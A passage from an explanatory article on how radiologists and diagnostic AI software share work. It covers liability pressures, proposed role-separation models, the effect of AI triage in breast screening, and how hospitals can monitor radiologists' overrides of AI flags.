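where *p* is the probability of a bleed after considering both the image and the output. The threshold is 5 per cent. If the radiologist also expects to suffer for having overruled a correct flag, and counts that as another 20 units, the condition becomes 39*p* > 1 − *p*, and the threshold falls to 2.5 per cent. A radiologist who has checked the flag and thinks a bleed 3 per cent likely will now order a scan that they consider a bad idea for the patient.

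With a large enough penalty, the radiologist would follow almost every flag regardless of its merit. This would raise *s*, because the radiologist would accept more correct flags, but lower *k*, because they would also give up more correct readings. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel legally compelled to follow up findings they doubted. An observer might mistake this reliance for trust or low self-efficacy.

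Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors in the first experiment were less likely to find radiologists liable when the radiologists had agreed with the AI than when they had disagreed. A radiologist who misses a bleed that the software also missed is therefore in a safer legal position than one who misses a bleed the software flagged, although the patient is no better off. If radiologists know this, they have less reason to search an unflagged scan again, and they might prefer not to switch on software whose flags could later count against them.

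### Separating the roles

If radiologists handle disagreements badly and the law punishes some of their choices, one answer is to arrange the work so that fewer disagreements arise. Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, and the physician Eric Topol proposed this in an editorial in the journal *Radiology*. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Rajpurkar says that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". The two propose three models:

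- In the AI-first model, software does the opening part of the work, such as summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- In the doctor-first model, the radiologist begins the diagnosis and software does complementary tasks, such as drafting the report and recommending follow-up.
- In the case-allocation model, software handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

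A hospital could combine the AI-first and doctor-first models. One example is a trauma centre that uses the AI-first model for chest X-rays overnight and the doctor-first model when teaching residents. The overnight arrangement separates the work of the software and the radiologist less than it seems to, because both review the same images. If the software's conclusion is on the screen when the radiologist starts work, anchoring is a problem again.

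Dividing cases between radiologists and AI has the most direct experimental support. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best arrangement for their chest X-rays, and it rarely involved showing a radiologist the AI's output. But letting software clear scans it judges normal, without a radiologist, can reduce the number of cancers found. If 10 of 1,000 women have breast cancer, software with a sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent would clear 892 mammograms, one of which shows a cancer. A radiologist who finds 90 per cent of cancers would find nine by reading all 1,000 mammograms, but about eight by reading only the 108 that the software passes on, if the radiologist's and the software's errors are unrelated.

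A more cautious setting reduces the loss. With a sensitivity of 99 per cent and a specificity of 60 per cent, the software would clear only 594 mammograms, saving less work, but the radiologist would find 8.9 cancers on average. The remaining mammograms would contain a higher share of cancers than radiologists are used to in screening, which might change how they read.

Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes to test their models by measuring accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes. They also want clinical certification of AI systems. Rajpurkar thinks the FDA should keep overseeing safety, but that independent bodies might judge how software fits into real workflows, which is beyond the FDA's traditional scope.

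### The case for reading together

Joint reading can improve a diagnosis when the radiologist and the software make different mistakes. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, cites a study in which 61 readers from 17 countries assessed 360 prostate MRI examinations. With AI, sensitivity rose from 94.3 to 96.8 per cent and specificity from 46.7 to 50.1 per cent. The AI must have helped readers distinguish the cases better, because greater caution alone would have raised sensitivity but lowered specificity. Other AI systems may not produce the same gains.

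According to the review, radiologists must also keep final supervision of everything AI does, for reasons of patient safety and liability, and borderline scans should always go to an expert. This conflicts with the part of the case-allocation model in which nobody looks at a cleared scan. Not all radiologists oppose such filtering. In interviews at nine sites in Denmark and Kenya, described in the review, radiologists imagined software that would filter out normal X-rays so that senior staff could concentrate on difficult cases. However, they wanted help to work better or faster, not automation of their tasks.

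Article 14 does not clearly settle the dispute. It requires that people be able to oversee a system, but it requires them to confirm each result separately only for certain biometric identification systems. A hospital might argue that it oversees cleared scans by auditing a sample. But if nobody opens a patient's scan, the power to override an output "in any particular situation" does little for that patient.

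Breast screening offers a compromise, because disagreements can go to another person. In one arrangement, simulated on more than 280,000 mammograms, the software's reading counts as the second reading when it agrees with the first radiologist's. Otherwise, a second radiologist reads the mammogram. This reduced second readings by up to 87 per cent without worsening screening performance. In another arrangement, tested in routine practice, two radiologists finish their readings first, and an arbitrator decides if the software flags the mammogram of a woman they would not recall. This found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls.

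In both arrangements, the first radiologist does not have to choose between their own judgement and the software's, so their self-efficacy should matter less. The arbitrator still has to assess the flag, but has no earlier reading of their own to defend. The weak point of the first arrangement is that no second radiologist looks if the first radiologist and the software miss the same cancer.

### Monitoring overrides

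Whichever arrangement a hospital chooses, it can record how often radiologists overrule the software. It should count rejected flags separately from reported findings that the software missed, because the two decisions carry different risks. It also needs to know which overrides were right. Biopsies and later scans can show this for only some patients, so experts would have to reread a random sample of scans blind.

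The right rate for rejecting flags depends on how common the disease is among the patients, although a fixed target would be easier to administer. When 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the software with 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity makes 180 flags, and a perfect radiologist would reject the half that are wrong. In the screening programme with 10 cancers per 1,000 women, a perfect radiologist would reject 92 per cent of the same software's flags. A hospital that limited rejections to 20 per cent would require radiologists to accept wrong flags in both settings.

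A radiologist can have the correct override rate and still make the wrong choices. Suppose two radiologists each see the 180 flags and reject 90. One rejects 80 false alarms and 10 real findings, and the other rejects 45 of each. Their override rates are identical, but the second has dismissed the findings of 35 more patients with the disease. If the hospital rewarded a low rate, both could improve their score by accepting flags without looking.

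Results for individual radiologists are also unreliable. If experts reread 200 rejected flags from a whole department and find that 10 were real, the share of wrong rejections is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 9 per cent. If one radiologist rejected 20 flags and one was real, the share is the same, but the interval runs from about 1 to 24 per cent, which is too wide to distinguish a careful reader from a careless one.

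The most useful addition would be a record of the radiologist's reading before the output appears. The double read that mock jurors favoured would produce one, and hospitals could then estimate *k* and *s* directly. They should also reread some scans on which the radiologist and the software agreed, because overrides cannot reveal mistakes that both made. However, a note that a radiologist saw a correct flag and rejected it could become evidence in a lawsuit. Radiologists who know that someone is counting their overrides may therefore override the software less often, even when doing so would protect a patient.
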